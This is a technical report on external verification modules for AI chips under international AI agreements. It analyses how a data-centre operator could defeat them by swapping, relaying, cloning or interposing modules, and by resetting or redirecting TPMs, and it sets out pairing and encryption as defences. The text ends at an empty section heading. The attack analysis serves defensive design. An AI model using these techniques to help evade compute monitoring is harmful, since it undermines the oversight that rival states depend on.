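# Swapping, cloning and relaying external verification modules for AI chips: attacks and countermeasures

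## What an external module proves, and what it leaves unproved

An external verification module is a small security device that sits beside an AI accelerator, the chip (usually a data-centre GPU) that trains and runs AI models. The module either sends signed statements about what the accelerator is doing or gives an approval that the accelerator needs to keep working. No treaty uses such modules yet, but they appear in proposals for international AI agreements under which rival states would limit or disclose their use of accelerators and would want to check on one another. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals and finds verification devices outside the chip in four of them.

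The operator runs the data centre and may try to evade the agreement. The verifier sends challenges to the modules and judges their answers. The scheme works only if each accelerator has its own module and that module actually reports on it. An operator with a lot of hardware has several ways to break this pairing while every module still produces valid signatures. No one appears to have published a test of such attacks on a treaty module fitted to a data-centre accelerator, so most of the evidence comes from related fields such as server security, smart cards and arms control, and it only partly applies.

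### Why states might want a separate device

Accelerators can already produce signed statements about themselves, called attestations. Under the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a set of security controls for AI data centres, an accelerator proves its identity and configuration to a remote party by signing a record of its start-up with a hardware-protected key.

The accelerator's maker supplies both the key and the circuits that guard it. If the United States had to rely on a Chinese-designed accelerator to report accurately on Chinese AI training, or the other way round, the maker would be one of the parties under suspicion. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) adds that makers of high-performance chips have commercial reasons to favour speed over security. It cites Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities that came to light in 2024 in Intel's and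 AMD's protected-computing features. Flaws in the silicon usually last for the life of the chip, and replacing four million of Nvidia's H100 accelerators at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

A separate module avoids some of these problems. It can be slow, simple and cheap, and its designers can publish everything about it. Baker and colleagues suggest that all parties use the same open design, and that the operator's side scan the devices and take apart a random sample. The operator has its own reason to insist on these checks, since a module with hidden functions could spy on a data centre or sabotage it. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest two open-source security chip designs, OpenTitan and Caliptra, as possible starting points. For states that cannot agree even on an open design, they sketch a device with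 two processors, one from each bloc, which locks if the processors' outputs differ.

Separate devices have a poor record too. Baker and colleagues mention a graduate student who used a laptop to break a certified Intel security module in 2020. They argue for the external module because its supply chain and design are easier to secure than those of a leading accelerator. They also accept that an external device must infer what the chip is doing, which makes it less precise, and that tight accounting might require one device per accelerator, or millions in total. One sensor per server rack would be cheaper but less precise. Koopmanschap and Barten still consider it an open question whether external measures can cover every case.

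### Where the module could sit

The best-developed proposal is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) describes an early form in which everything that enters or leaves the accelerator passes through a secure processor, and one tamper-proof enclosure holds both. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) presents the device as a stand-in for the trusted third party that rival states lack. For instance, it could sign a claim that training a model took less than an agreed amount of computation, without disclosing the exact figure.

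Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, estimate that building verification into accelerators would take 3.7 to 7.9 years, from when a manufacturer starts work until the new chips displace the old ones in frontier AI development. Because of this delay, they also consider parts that could be added to existing machines, and they discuss four places to put them.

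A **power sensor** measures the electricity that the accelerator draws and needs no access to its data. An existing FlexHEG prototype works this way. In the newest test of the idea, *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026), Kimpson clamped a current probe round a supply cable of one Nvidia H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of work. A statistical model fitted only to permitted work (idling and running a small AI model) flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second stretches that contained forbidden training, including training disguised in five different ways. Run as a continuous monitor, it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among permitted work, with a median delay of three seconds. These results are strong evidence that a power sensor can reveal forbidden training on the accelerator it measures. However, Kimpson assumes that the verifier owns the probe, that the operator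 cannot touch it, and that it is clamped round the right cable.

A module could plug into a PCIe slot, the standard server socket for drives and other add-on cards. Petrie and Aarne note that each tray in Nvidia's NVL72, a rack of 72 accelerators, has eight slots for drives, some of which may be free. Nvidia lets other companies' devices read the accelerator's memory directly, so a module in a slot could in principle inspect the computation's data. But the reads pass through several other components, and a sophisticated operator might use any of them to return false data. Nvidia's Confidential Computing, a mode that protects customers' data from outsiders, also currently blocks such reads.

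A module could replace the network card that connects a server to the rest of the data centre, where it could monitor or block traffic on the main route between servers. Operators do swap these cards. Amazon, for example, fits its own in its NVL72 systems. However, data that accelerators in the same rack exchange over Nvidia's private links never reaches the card. On an H100, these links carry up to 900 gigabytes a second, compared with 128 for the route to the wider network. The large cloud companies would also have to give up networking hardware and encryption they built themselves, which Petrie and Aarne expect to be possible but costly.

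**The management board.** Most servers have a small controller that supervises power, temperature and start-up. A newer standard, the Datacenter Secure Control Module, puts this controller on a replaceable board. Antmicro (2026), an engineering company, helped produce an open-source reference design for such boards, which a treaty version could build on. The board is easy to change because it already receives power readings and has little effect on the accelerator's performance. But Petrie and Aarne warn that its readings may be easier to fake because it lies off the main data path.

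They also warn more generally, for all four places, that a part added after manufacture may be easier to decouple from the accelerator than one built into it. As a defence, they suggest an enclosure that can also be added later. In the 2025 overview, Petrie and colleagues consider the extreme case of a FlexHEG chip inside a weapon, and call preventing anyone from swapping it out in a conflict "a very difficult problem".

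*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes tapping every data-carrying wire that leaves a cluster instead of fitting modules to accelerators. The taps would record a cryptographic fingerprint of all the data that passes, so that an auditor can later demand the original data. The verifier would no longer need to know which module belongs to which chip, but it would need to know that it had found every wire.

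### One challenge and one answer

Suppose that the verifier wants a statement from module 17, which its register lists as belonging to accelerator 17. The exchange depends on a pair of keys. The private key stays inside the module and produces signatures. Anyone may hold the public key, which can check those signatures but cannot make them. *BOLT* (2025), a paper on secure accelerators, sets out the usual sequence for an accelerator that attests to its own state, and a module could follow the same steps:

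1. The verifier sends a nonce, a fresh random number that nobody could have predicted.
2. The module puts together a short report. It contains the nonce, the module's identity number, a fingerprint of the software that the module is running, and its latest readings from the accelerator.
3. The module signs the report with its private key and returns it.
4. The verifier finds the certificate for module 17, a signed record from whoever oversaw production, which ties that identity number to a public key.
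5. With the public key the verifier checks the signature. It also checks that the nonce is the one it has just sent and that the software fingerprint is on the approved list.

In commercial practice, the accelerator's maker keeps the public keys. That would hardly satisfy rival states, so Petrie and Aarne suggest that every party that monitors production publish its own table of keys. Outsiders can then compare the tables for discrepancies.

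The nonce rules out a recording of an old answer. The signature shows that whoever answered could use module 17's private key, and the certificate shows that the factory put that key in a genuine module. If the module is sound, the fingerprint shows that it is running approved software.

None of this establishes where module 17 is or which accelerator it is attached to, because a valid signature shows only which key produced it. Adding the accelerator's serial number to the report changes little, because either an installer typed that number in or the module received it over a cable that the operator controls.

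This gap is specific to external devices. When an accelerator signs its own report, the key and the computing circuits are on the same piece of silicon, so identifying one very nearly identifies the other. Moving the key to a separate device that both sides can trust breaks this physical link, so the designer has a trustworthy signer but can no longer be certain that it is reporting on the right chip.

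### Four ways to exploit the gap

The whole arrangement has two links:

`verifier <--- network ---> module <--- slot, cable or clamp ---> accelerator`

Both run through the operator's building. The only secret in the picture is the private key inside the module.

*Module swapping* exploits the link between module and accelerator. The operator moves one genuine module among several accelerators, or switches its connection electronically, so that it passes checks for all of them. A clamp-on current sensor is the easiest to move because it can be shifted from one cable to another without interrupting the work. The operator's gain depends on the sharing factor, which is the number of accelerators one module can serve this way without failing a check.

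A *relay attack* usually exploits the link between verifier and module. The verifier sends its challenge to the place where module 17 should be. Equipment there forwards it to the real module 17, which may be in another room or city, and passes the answer back unaltered. A relay can also exploit the link between module and accelerator. If the module challenges its accelerator to confirm that it is present, the operator can forward that challenge to an accelerator elsewhere that is doing innocent work.

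*Cloning* copies a genuine module's secrets, including its private key, into a second device, so the two devices' answers look the same. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) treats this as the main security problem for chips or add-on processors that report their own location, because someone who extracts the key can make the device appear to be anywhere. Cloning can also do more widespread damage than a swap, because a key can be copied into any number of devices.

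In *interposition*, the genuine module stays in place, and the operator inserts a device, called an interposer, between it and the accelerator to read or alter the data passing between them. This is a man-in-the-middle attack. One example would be the false memory contents that Petrie and Aarne fear in the expansion slot. The module would then put a valid signature on a false account of its accelerator.

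Although relays and interposers both sit in the middle of a connection, they require different defences. Encryption and signatures on the link can stop an interposer from changing messages unnoticed, but they don't stop a relay, which can forward messages without reading or changing them.

| Attack | What the operator needs | What the operator gains | What can reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Module swapping | Access to the module or its connector | One module accounts for several accelerators | Challenges to all modules at once; an inspector who finds an accelerator without a module |
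| Relay attack | Forwarding equipment and a fast connection | A genuine device appears to be where it is not | Extra delay in the answer |
| Cloning | The private key, from a module or from the factory | Many devices that pass as one genuine module | Two answers at once under one identity |
| Interposition | Access to the slot or cable | A correctly signed report with false contents | A second, independent measurement that disagrees; inspection of the connection |

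An operator can combine these attacks. For example, a clone with no true readings of its own could report readings supplied by an interposer. An attack can also begin outside the data centre. Aarne and Petrie include interference during manufacture and the diversion of devices to a secret site among the routes an oversight body would have to watch.

### Reporting, enabling and the value of a broken seal

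How much an attack achieves depends on what the module is for. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes mechanisms that give outsiders a view of AI development from mechanisms that enforce rules on it. External modules can be divided the same way.

A reporting module only sends signed statements. If the operator unplugs it, the accelerator keeps running, and the only sign is a missing response. The verifier therefore needs a complete list of the accelerators whose modules should respond, because an operator can avoid this check without attacking any module by keeping an accelerator off the list.

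An enabling module issues an approval that the accelerator needs to keep running. O'Gara and colleagues describe a version called offline licensing, in which a chip runs only while it holds a current licence. Removing the module makes the chip unusable, so an attacker tries to spread one module's approval over more accelerators than it should cover, instead of producing a false account as they would with a reporting module. A relay that could support that false account can be used here to distribute licences.

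The scheme needs a component that stops working when the approval is missing. If that component is the accelerator, the scheme again depends on the maker whom the verifier distrusts, and changes to the accelerator's built-in software generally need the maker's signature. The four retrofit positions offer only partial substitutes. A current clamp cannot stop anything. A replacement network card can cut a server off from the others, but the accelerators can still work together inside their rack. A management board could switch the server off unless the operator bypasses it.

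Physical protection involves a similar choice. A tamper-evident module shows afterwards that someone has opened or moved it, while a tamper-responsive one immediately erases its keys or disables the accelerator. Petrie and Aarne consider tamper evidence sufficient for verification, where the state under inspection wants to appear compliant and could not open large numbers of devices unnoticed. Evidence is not sufficient for a promise about future use, because a state that has decided to break the treaty openly does not care whether its tampering is detected. The protection then has to disable the accelerator before the attacker gets past it.

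Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, also argues for making tampering evident rather than trying to build unbreakable hardware, by analogy with the seals and inspections of the International Atomic Energy Agency. This is persuasive for swapping and interposition, because both usually require the operator to disturb many modules or connections and leave them disturbed. It is weaker against cloning, where opening one module may yield a key that works in copies until somebody discovers the theft and revokes the key. A relay on the network side may leave no mark on the module. Although tamper-responsive enclosures would make a module harder to open, Petrie and Aarne think a nation-state could probably defeat even the best of today's enclosures, at a cost per device that they find hard to estimate.

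## Working out what an evader would gain

Since a determined state could probably defeat any enclosure, a designer needs to know how much an attack is worth before deciding what to spend on stopping it. Petrie and Aarne set a modest standard: evasion should cost most actors more than it brings them. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, adds the risk of getting caught. Putting the two together, an operator has reason to attack the modules if

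`gain > cost of the attack + (chance of detection × penalty)`

Diplomats set the penalty. The designer of the module can influence the other three.

### What the operator wants from a module

With a reporting module, the operator wants a signed statement that the accelerator is idle or doing its declared work, when it is actually training something undeclared. With an enabling module, the operator gains most if one module can unlock many accelerators.

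How an operator can hide training depends on how strictly the verifier checks module identities. If the verifier accepts a signature from any genuine module, one module can answer for every accelerator in the building. If the register ties each accelerator to a particular key, module 17 cannot sign for its neighbours, but the operator can attach several modules to one idle accelerator. Modules 17, 18 and 19 then all report accurately that accelerator 17 is idle, while accelerators 18 and 19 train a model. This attack requires a full set of modules, but no false readings or stolen keys.

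### The sharing factor

Suppose the verifier sends each accelerator a challenge every *T* seconds, and each challenge occupies a module for *t* seconds. If nothing binds the module to one accelerator, it can answer for about *T*/*t* accelerators before the first one is challenged again. With hourly challenges that take one second each, one module could cover about 3,600 accelerators.

That is a ceiling. The operator also loses *s* seconds switching the module from one accelerator to the next, and *d* seconds while the module waits for messages to cross the network. The sharing factor becomes

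`N = T / (t + s + d)`, rounded down.

The formula assumes that challenges arrive one after another. If the verifier challenges every accelerator at the same moment, the deadline for answers replaces the interval *T*, because the module has only until then to answer. The examples below all use a one-second challenge.

| Situation | Time available | Time per accelerator | Sharing factor |
|---|---|---|---|
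| Hourly challenges in turn, no other delay | 3,600 s | 1 s | 3,600 |
| The same, with 0.4 s to switch electronically and 0.1 s of network delay | 3,600 s | 1.5 s | 2,400 |
| The same, but a technician takes five minutes to move the module | 3,600 s | 301 s | 11 |
| All challenges at once, electronic switching, ten-second deadline | 10 s | 1.5 s | 6 |
| All challenges at once, electronic switching, two-second deadline | 2 s | 1.5 s | 1 |

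Challenges at random times fall between these cases. If *N* accelerators share a module and each receives one challenge of length *t* at a random moment in every period *T*, about *N*(*N* − 1)*t*/*T* pairs of challenges will overlap per period. With hourly one-second challenges and 60 accelerators, that is roughly one overlap an hour. With two accelerators, it is one in 1,800 hours, or 75 days. Random timing therefore exposes heavy sharing much faster than light sharing. It also works only if the deadline is barely longer than an honest answer takes, because otherwise the module can answer overlapping challenges one after the other and still meet both deadlines.

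A verifier could also make *t* longer by requiring every report to include an unbroken record of the past hour and rejecting any record it has seen before. Then *t* equals *T* and the sharing factor is one, although the record could still come from the wrong accelerator.

Enabling modules are harder to protect with timing, because the operator can usually stagger the accelerators' requests for approval so that they don't overlap, and so reach the full sharing factor given by the formula. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) describes a form of offline licensing built into the accelerator and bases one calculation on two licences a day. In that design the licences come from a distant authoriser, but a module that issued them on the same schedule, taking one second for each, would have a sharing factor of 43,200.

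In Petrie's design, each accelerator contains thousands of small circuits that need their own licences, so a module would need more time for each accelerator. If an accelerator needed 1,000 signatures at a hundredth of a second each, the factor would fall to 4,320. But Petrie also recommends licences that last for days, so that a network failure does not shut down honest users, and every extra day raises the factor.

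### What each attack costs

Swapping and relaying take little effort because the attacker doesn't have to extract the module's secrets. *simTPM* (2019) proposes a removable version of the trusted platform module, a security chip that records how a computer started up. It warns that unless something binds the module to its machine, an attacker could plug it into another machine and feed it any start-up record. *Misbinding Attacks on Secure Device Pairing and Bootstrapping* (2019) describes the relay version, known as a cuckoo attack. An ordinary cuckoo attacker must first take over somebody else's computer, but a data centre operator already controls the machines and the cables between them.

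Nobody has priced these attacks on a treaty module, so the comparison below can only give the kind of cost involved.

| Attack | Access needed | Fixed cost | Cost per extra accelerator | How well it scales | What it leaves to be found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Module swapping | The module and its slot, cable or clamp | Almost nothing by hand; switching equipment if automatic | A few minutes' labour, or one more connection | Up to the sharing factor if any genuine module will do; otherwise one moved module per accelerator | Modules in the wrong place, added switches, late answers |
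| Relay attack | The network at both ends | Forwarding equipment and software | One more connection and a share of the genuine device's time | Up to the sharing factor, which falls with distance | Extra delay, forwarding equipment |
| Cloning | The inside of a module, or the factory's keys | High: a laboratory and some modules to ruin, or an insider | Close to nothing if one key works everywhere; a further extraction if each accelerator needs its own | Almost without limit in the first case, badly in the second | Two answers under one identity, damaged or missing modules |
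| Interposition | Every connection between module and accelerator | Developing a device that produces believable readings | One device and its installation | In step with hardware and labour | A device on every connection, readings that disagree with other measurements |

The evader's gain varies most with cloning. Ansari argues that attacks requiring work on every chip, such as editing its circuits, do not scale to thousands of chips, even for a state. A backdoor added during design or manufacture does scale, because it affects a whole production run. Stealing a key scales like a backdoor if every module holds the same key, but like a chip-by-chip attack if each module has its own. Petrie therefore recommends that any secrets stored on a chip be unique to that chip. This would not help if someone stole the authoriser's key, which could be used to produce unlimited licences.

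Published costs for extracting a key vary enormously between devices, so a designer should be wary of any single figure for the fixed cost of cloning.

### A site with 10,000 accelerators

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposed treaty with commentary, puts the price of 16 Nvidia H100s at about $500,000 in mid-2025. That is roughly $31,000 each, so 10,000 would cost about $310 million. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that a site with that many chips would draw about 10 megawatts.

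In the first case, the site uses enabling modules, and its accelerators need hourly approval, which they accept from any genuine module. Suppose the verifier has shut the site down by refusing to renew its modules, but the operator still has a few working modules elsewhere. At the table's sharing factor of 2,400, five modules could restart all 10,000 accelerators. The operator would regain the use of $310 million of hardware for the price of some switches and network equipment, unless the modules had a cap on how many approvals they could issue.

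Suppose that the accelerators have reporting modules and the operator wants to divert 1,000 of the 10,000 to undeclared training for 90 days. If each one performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40 percent of an H100's rated speed, together they would complete about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. For comparison, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 slightly restricted H100s for 56 days, according to Petrie and Aarne. The diverted accelerators would supply more than three-quarters as many chip-days.

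The cost of hiding them depends on the verifier's checks:

- If the verifier accepts any genuine module and sends its hourly challenges in turn, five modules can answer for the whole site. The operator needs 1,667 if all the challenges arrive at once with a ten-second deadline, and one for every accelerator if the deadline is two seconds.
- If each accelerator has its own registered key, the operator must move 1,000 modules to accelerators doing permitted work. At five minutes each this takes 83 hours, or about a day for a team of ten. It also leaves 1,000 misplaced modules for a random inspection to find.
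- Interposers would leave the modules in place, but the operator would need 1,000 of them. Even at $1,000 each they would cost $1 million, against $31 million for the accelerators they free.
- Clones would require 1,000 separate key extractions.

Making an attack more expensive helps only up to a point, because the operator could instead buy accelerators secretly and house them in a building unknown to the verifier. Scher and Thiergart think a state could probably hide a cluster of 5,000 chips if it could obtain them. Koopmanschap and Barten say satellite surveillance is reliable only above about 10 megawatts, and estimate that around a million AI chips have no known owner. Once an attack costs much more per accelerator than $31,000 plus the cost of housing and hiding a new one, a rational operator will build the secret site instead. If the treaty cuts off the supply of untracked chips, the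 accelerators already under supervision become more valuable and their modules need stronger protection.

### Who might attack, and how many accelerators they would need

*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Washington think tank CNAS, distinguishes minimally, covertly and openly adversarial settings. Later papers describe the attackers in more detail. A module that is adequate against one attacker can be useless against another.

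**A covert project without state backing.** Petrie considers a secret $1 billion project whose operators want to unlock at least 10,000 chips. At mid-2025 prices, the chips alone would cost almost a third of the budget. Ansari expects groups like this to manage physical attacks on selected devices but not on an industrial scale, which makes swapping and relaying their natural choices. A company evading its own government is further limited because any employee who knows could become a whistleblower. Petrie and Aarne give the example of Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests, in which dozens of people took part.

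A **covert state** could assign hundreds of specialists, and it might help design the modules and plant a weakness in them, but it still has to avoid detection. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) defines a covert adversary as one that exploits any gap it finds but complies where detection is likely. Cankaya points out that a covert attacker has to stay hidden every time, whereas an open one can keep trying. This makes the last column of the cost table the most important one for a treaty. The covert state's main advantage is that it can rehearse in private on copies of the equipment, so the attacks it uses will be ones that have worked reliably.

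**A state in open breach** can unplug its reporting modules, so only enabling modules still constrain it. Petrie and Aarne imagine thousands of experts looking for a flaw that works on every accelerator the state owns. A high sharing factor would make that search unnecessary.

For most of the rules under discussion, a few stolen accelerators would make little difference. Ten accelerators would need almost 25 years to do what 1,000 can do in 90 days. Baker and colleagues limit their proposals to activities that use thousands of high-end chips for several months. Checking smaller activities would mean intruding on less powerful computers and even consumer hardware, and methods based on samples and approximate measurements might not distinguish a small violation from noise.

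Breaking rules about the use of finished models may take fewer chips than breaking limits on training. Aarne and Petrie note that a few compromised devices would be enough for some forbidden fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) or small-scale use, and that one might be enough to smuggle a powerful model out. Baker and colleagues also concede that a frontier model may not need large-scale deployment to be dangerous. A scheme that tolerates ten unmonitored accelerators in 10,000 could therefore enforce a limit on training but fail completely to contain a model.

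Even for training, proposals differ on how much computation to allow. Of the eight that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, four would ban training above a set amount of computation, and these limits range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. In 90 days, the 1,000 diverted accelerators would exceed only the strictest limit, while all 10,000 would exceed the two strictest.

The number of accelerators needed for a given capability will probably fall as algorithms improve. Distributed training also lets an operator combine accelerators from several sites, so a verifier cannot judge each site's losses separately. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* already proposes monitoring any cluster larger than 16 H100s. A single enabling module with a sharing factor of 17 could unlock a cluster above that threshold.

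## Pairing each module with one accelerator and protecting the connection

Pairing uses cryptographic keys to tie each module to one accelerator, so that the verifier accepts module 17's report only if accelerator 17 took part in producing it. One module can then no longer serve 17 accelerators, because only one of them will work with it. If an operator attaches modules 17, 18 and 19 to accelerator 17 while it is idle, modules 18 and 19 will fail the check because they are connected to the wrong chip.

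Pairing works only if the accelerator has a secret that the operator cannot read, and firmware (built-in software) that uses the secret on request. Usually only the accelerator's maker can provide these, so pairing brings back some of the dependence on the maker that a separate module is meant to avoid.

### Pairing step by step

No one appears to have published a pairing procedure for treaty modules, but server security standards already contain most of the parts. For module 17 and accelerator 17, it could go like this:

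1. Representatives of the operator and the verifier meet at the data centre, or at the plant that assembles the servers. They inspect both devices and connect them directly. If the operator did this alone, it could put a device of its own in place of either one.
2. Each device proves its identity by signing a nonce from the other and presenting its certificate. The module's certificate comes from the parties that oversaw its production, and the accelerator's usually comes from its maker.
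3. The devices create a shared secret. Each sends the other a public value, and combines the value it receives with a private one of its own. Both arrive at the same number, which never crosses the connection. They also sign what they send, so that nobody in the middle can substitute other values.
4. The module stores the secret in its protected memory. The accelerator stores it in memory that survives a power cut and that the operator cannot read.
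5. Both parties record the pairing in the register. The entry contains the identity numbers and public keys of both devices, fingerprints of their firmware, the server and slot, the date and the witnesses' names. It must leave out the shared secret, because anyone who read it there could impersonate either device.
6. At each later session, the devices exchange new nonces and combine them with the stored secret to make a temporary session key. Each device then uses this key to compute a short code that it could not produce without the secret. The exchange also includes the verifier's nonce, so the accelerator cannot have answered in advance. The module signs the result and sends it to the verifier.

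In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues reconstructed how Nvidia's H100 proves its identity. Nvidia burns a unique key into each chip during manufacture, and a chain of certificates links that key to the company's root certificate. The chip signs its reports with a second key, which it derives from the built-in secret and measurements of its firmware, so changing the firmware changes the signing key.

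For the key exchange, a designer could use the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), an industry standard that lets the components of a server authenticate one another. Since version 1.2, it has included an exchange in which both devices prove their identities.

Pairing does not always require the accelerator to store anything new. A reporting module could store its accelerator's public key and reject every other chip, and the two could establish a new shared secret at each start. With an enabling module, the accelerator must also store the module's identity. Otherwise it would accept approval from any genuine module, and pairing would not reduce the sharing factor.

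The verifier can also ask for evidence from both ends of the connection. The Trusted Computing Group's *TPM Active Interposer Mitigation Guidance for Data Centers* (2026), a draft for public comment, describes how to do this for the trusted platform modules (TPMs) on server boards. The main processor records the public key of the TPM it is communicating with, and this record changes the processor's own key and certificate. A remote verifier can then tell from the processor's evidence which TPM the processor used. In a treaty scheme, accelerator 17 would record module 17's public key in the same way. This design requires the processor to have its own secret, which many accelerators lack.

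### When the accelerator has no usable secret

Wang, Huang and colleagues' *SoK* surveyed 44 accelerators used in research on protected computing. Of these, 34 had no support for attestation, and only three makers (Huawei, Graphcore and Nvidia) had built complete attestation into particular chips. The sample includes old gaming cards and phone processors, so it probably overstates the problem in data centres. But the 34 also include Nvidia's V100 and A100 and two generations of Google's TPU, all data-centre chips. AMD plans to build the open-source Caliptra design into future GPUs.

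If an accelerator has no secret but has somewhere safe to keep one, the verifier could ask the maker to add it through a firmware update. Another option is to physically fix the module and accelerator together. Petrie and colleagues suggest special seals and cameras for accelerators already in use. Petrie and Aarne describe an enclosure with a conductive mesh in its walls. The module derives its key from measurements of the mesh's electrical properties, so damage to the wall changes the measurements and the key is lost. This ties the module to the enclosure, but the verifier still depends on the witnesses who saw which accelerator went inside.

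Some designs put a separate security device on the connection to the accelerator and have that device attest on the accelerator's behalf. This doesn't help much with verifying a treaty, because the signature identifies the security device but not the chip behind it.

If the accelerator has an identity key from its maker, using it is the easiest choice. The verifier then has to trust that the maker kept no copy of the key and gave no other chip the same identity. An operator with a copy could run a program that impersonates the accelerator while the real one trains a model. The maker also signs the firmware that controls the key. In Nvidia's case, as Gu and colleagues describe, the standard check relies on Nvidia's own online services to confirm that a certificate is still valid and to provide the correct firmware measurements.

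Relying on the maker's keys still requires less trust than accepting everything the accelerator reports about itself, because the verifier relies on the maker only to establish which chip is present and on the module to establish what the chip is doing. How much this remaining trust matters depends on who is inspecting whom. The United States would give up little by relying on Nvidia's keys when inspecting Nvidia chips in a Chinese data centre. China would give up much more by relying on them when inspecting the same chips in an American data centre, and would have good reason to insist on sealed enclosures as well.

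### One key per pair or one key for many

If each module and its accelerator share a key that no other pair has, a thief who opens one module can impersonate only that pair. A site with 10,000 pairs needs 10,000 keys, but each device stores only one. Putting the same secret in every module and accelerator at the site would be the simplest scheme to manage, but it would provide almost no pairing, because any module could answer with any accelerator.

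Connections between accelerators are harder. If every accelerator might talk to every other and each link had its own key, a site with *n* accelerators would need

`n × (n − 1) / 2`

keys, which is 49,995,000 for 10,000 accelerators. Storage isn't the main problem, since 9,999 keys of 32 bytes take up only about 320 kilobytes on each device. The devices would, however, have to carry out almost 50 million key exchanges, and a sender would have to encrypt the same data again for each recipient.

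Petrie and Aarne propose a lower-overhead protocol for clusters of accelerators with FlexHEG devices. The operator first declares which devices may send data to which others. Each device looks up the public keys of its approved recipients in a local table or by requesting permission from an outside governance system. It creates one random key for everything it sends, encrypts a copy of that key for each recipient, and distributes the copies. Using one key for all recipients suits AI training, where one accelerator often sends the same data to many others.

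The weakness is that every recipient holds the sender's key. Suppose devices B and C both receive data from A. An attacker who compromises C can read everything A sends under that key and can also send B false messages that appear to come from A. One compromised device therefore exposes every device that sends it data, which means all 9,999 others in a 10,000-device cluster where every device sends data to every other.

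| Arrangement for 10,000 accelerators | Number of secret keys | What an attacker gains from one compromised device |
|---|---|---|
| One key for the whole site | 1 | The ability to impersonate any device |
| One key per module-accelerator pair | 10,000 | Control of one pair's connection |
| One key per sender | 10,000 | The ability to read and fake messages from every sender it listens to |
| One key per link between accelerators | 49,995,000 | Control of that device's own 9,999 links |

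As a partial remedy, Petrie and Aarne suggest that each sender occasionally use its private key to sign a fingerprint of what it has sent. C doesn't have A's private key, so it could not produce A's signature, and B would eventually notice the false messages. B may have acted on them by then, which matters more if the messages contain approvals than if they contain readings for a monthly report.

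The connection between a module and its accelerator has only two ends, so a shared sender key has no benefit there. A designer can use one key per pair even if the accelerators use FlexHEG's protocol among themselves, as long as the two systems never use the same keys.

### What encryption does to an interposer

Once the module and accelerator share a session key, they can use authenticated encryption, which scrambles each message and adds a code that only someone with the key can compute. An interposer on the cable cannot read the messages, and if it alters one or inserts its own, the code will be wrong. If the devices also number their messages, the interposer cannot replay or drop one undetected. As Petrie and Aarne note, the standard cipher for fast links can reveal its key if a device uses the same number twice, so a device that loses count after a reset must start again with a new key.

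The interposer can still relay everything unchanged, which only a separate check, such as measuring the delay, can reveal. The interposer can also cut the connection, which would stop an accelerator with an enabling module. For reporting modules, however, the treaty has to state how long a gap in reports is allowed.

Encryption also protects only the data that passes through it. The clearest example is a current clamp, which can't verify which chip it is measuring because electric current carries no signature. The operator could leave module 17's data cable on accelerator 17 and put its clamp around the power cable of accelerator 40, which is idle. The pairing check would succeed, but the module would report genuine power readings from the wrong chip.

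### Evidence from TPMs

TPMs provide the longest record of attacks on a separate security chip and its connection. OSFC's *Protecting TPM Commands from Active Interposers*, a 2022 conference talk, put the cost of compromising a TPM on a modern server at under $30 and noted that modular servers make the attack easier. According to the Trusted Computing Group, some servers already have programmable chips between the processor and the TPM, and an attacker who takes control of one remotely might be able to use it as an interposer without adding hardware.

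Linux uses encrypted and authenticated sessions to protect this connection. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *TPM Security*, the computer and the TPM share no secret at start-up, so the computer must request a public key over the unprotected connection. An interposer can substitute its own key then. Later, when more software is running, the computer can check the key against the TPM manufacturer's certificate. If the check succeeds, the connection was secure from the start. If it fails, the owner knows there is an interposer, but any secret used in the meantime may have leaked. The protection also depends on the TPM not restarting, because a restart changes the key and makes the old sessions fail.

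Those protections rely on the computer running trustworthy software. Werling, Zahin and Seifert (2025), in *Not Discrete Enough*, started a laptop and a desktop from an operating system that they controlled, reset the TPM without restarting the computer, and gave it a false record of a normal start-up. On both machines, the TPM released the disk encryption key. The attack took less than ten minutes of physical access and at most $5 of equipment. Encrypting the connection would not have stopped it, because the attackers could open new, valid sessions after the reset.

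A data centre operator already controls the host software, so this attack also works against any treaty module whose secure connection ends in a driver on the server. The connection has to end inside the accelerator, in hardware that the operator can't reprogram. Werling, Zahin and Seifert recommend building the TPM into the processor. But for rival states, that would put the module back inside a chip whose maker one of them distrusts.

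The Trusted Computing Group's draft describes a more elaborate attack, called TPM redirection. An operator who wants to run forbidden software sends the true start-up measurements to a second TPM, which may be an emulator, and sends false, harmless-looking measurements to the genuine one. The operator then reconnects the genuine TPM before anyone requests a report. The processor detects no missing commands. The defence is the record described earlier, in which the processor records which TPM's public key it received, so the evidence shows that a second TPM was used.

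The draft leaves out attacks that involve opening a chip, stealing its built-in secrets, reading keys from the server's memory or exploiting unknown software flaws. Leaving these out is reasonable for a commercial cloud, but a state evading a treaty could try all four, so the draft's measures are a minimum for a treaty module.

Manufacturers are starting to sell protection for the TPM connection. HP has announced TPM Guard and, as ITPro's *HP to make fix for TPM vulnerability an industry standard* reported, wants other companies to adopt the approach. wolfSSL's *Hardware-Backed Security Using wolfTPM with SPDM* describes software for TPMs that encrypt the connection with SPDM and can run in an "SPDM-only mode". A treaty module needs a mode like that because an interposer can use unencrypted commands if the module accepts them.

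### A pairing that failed in practice

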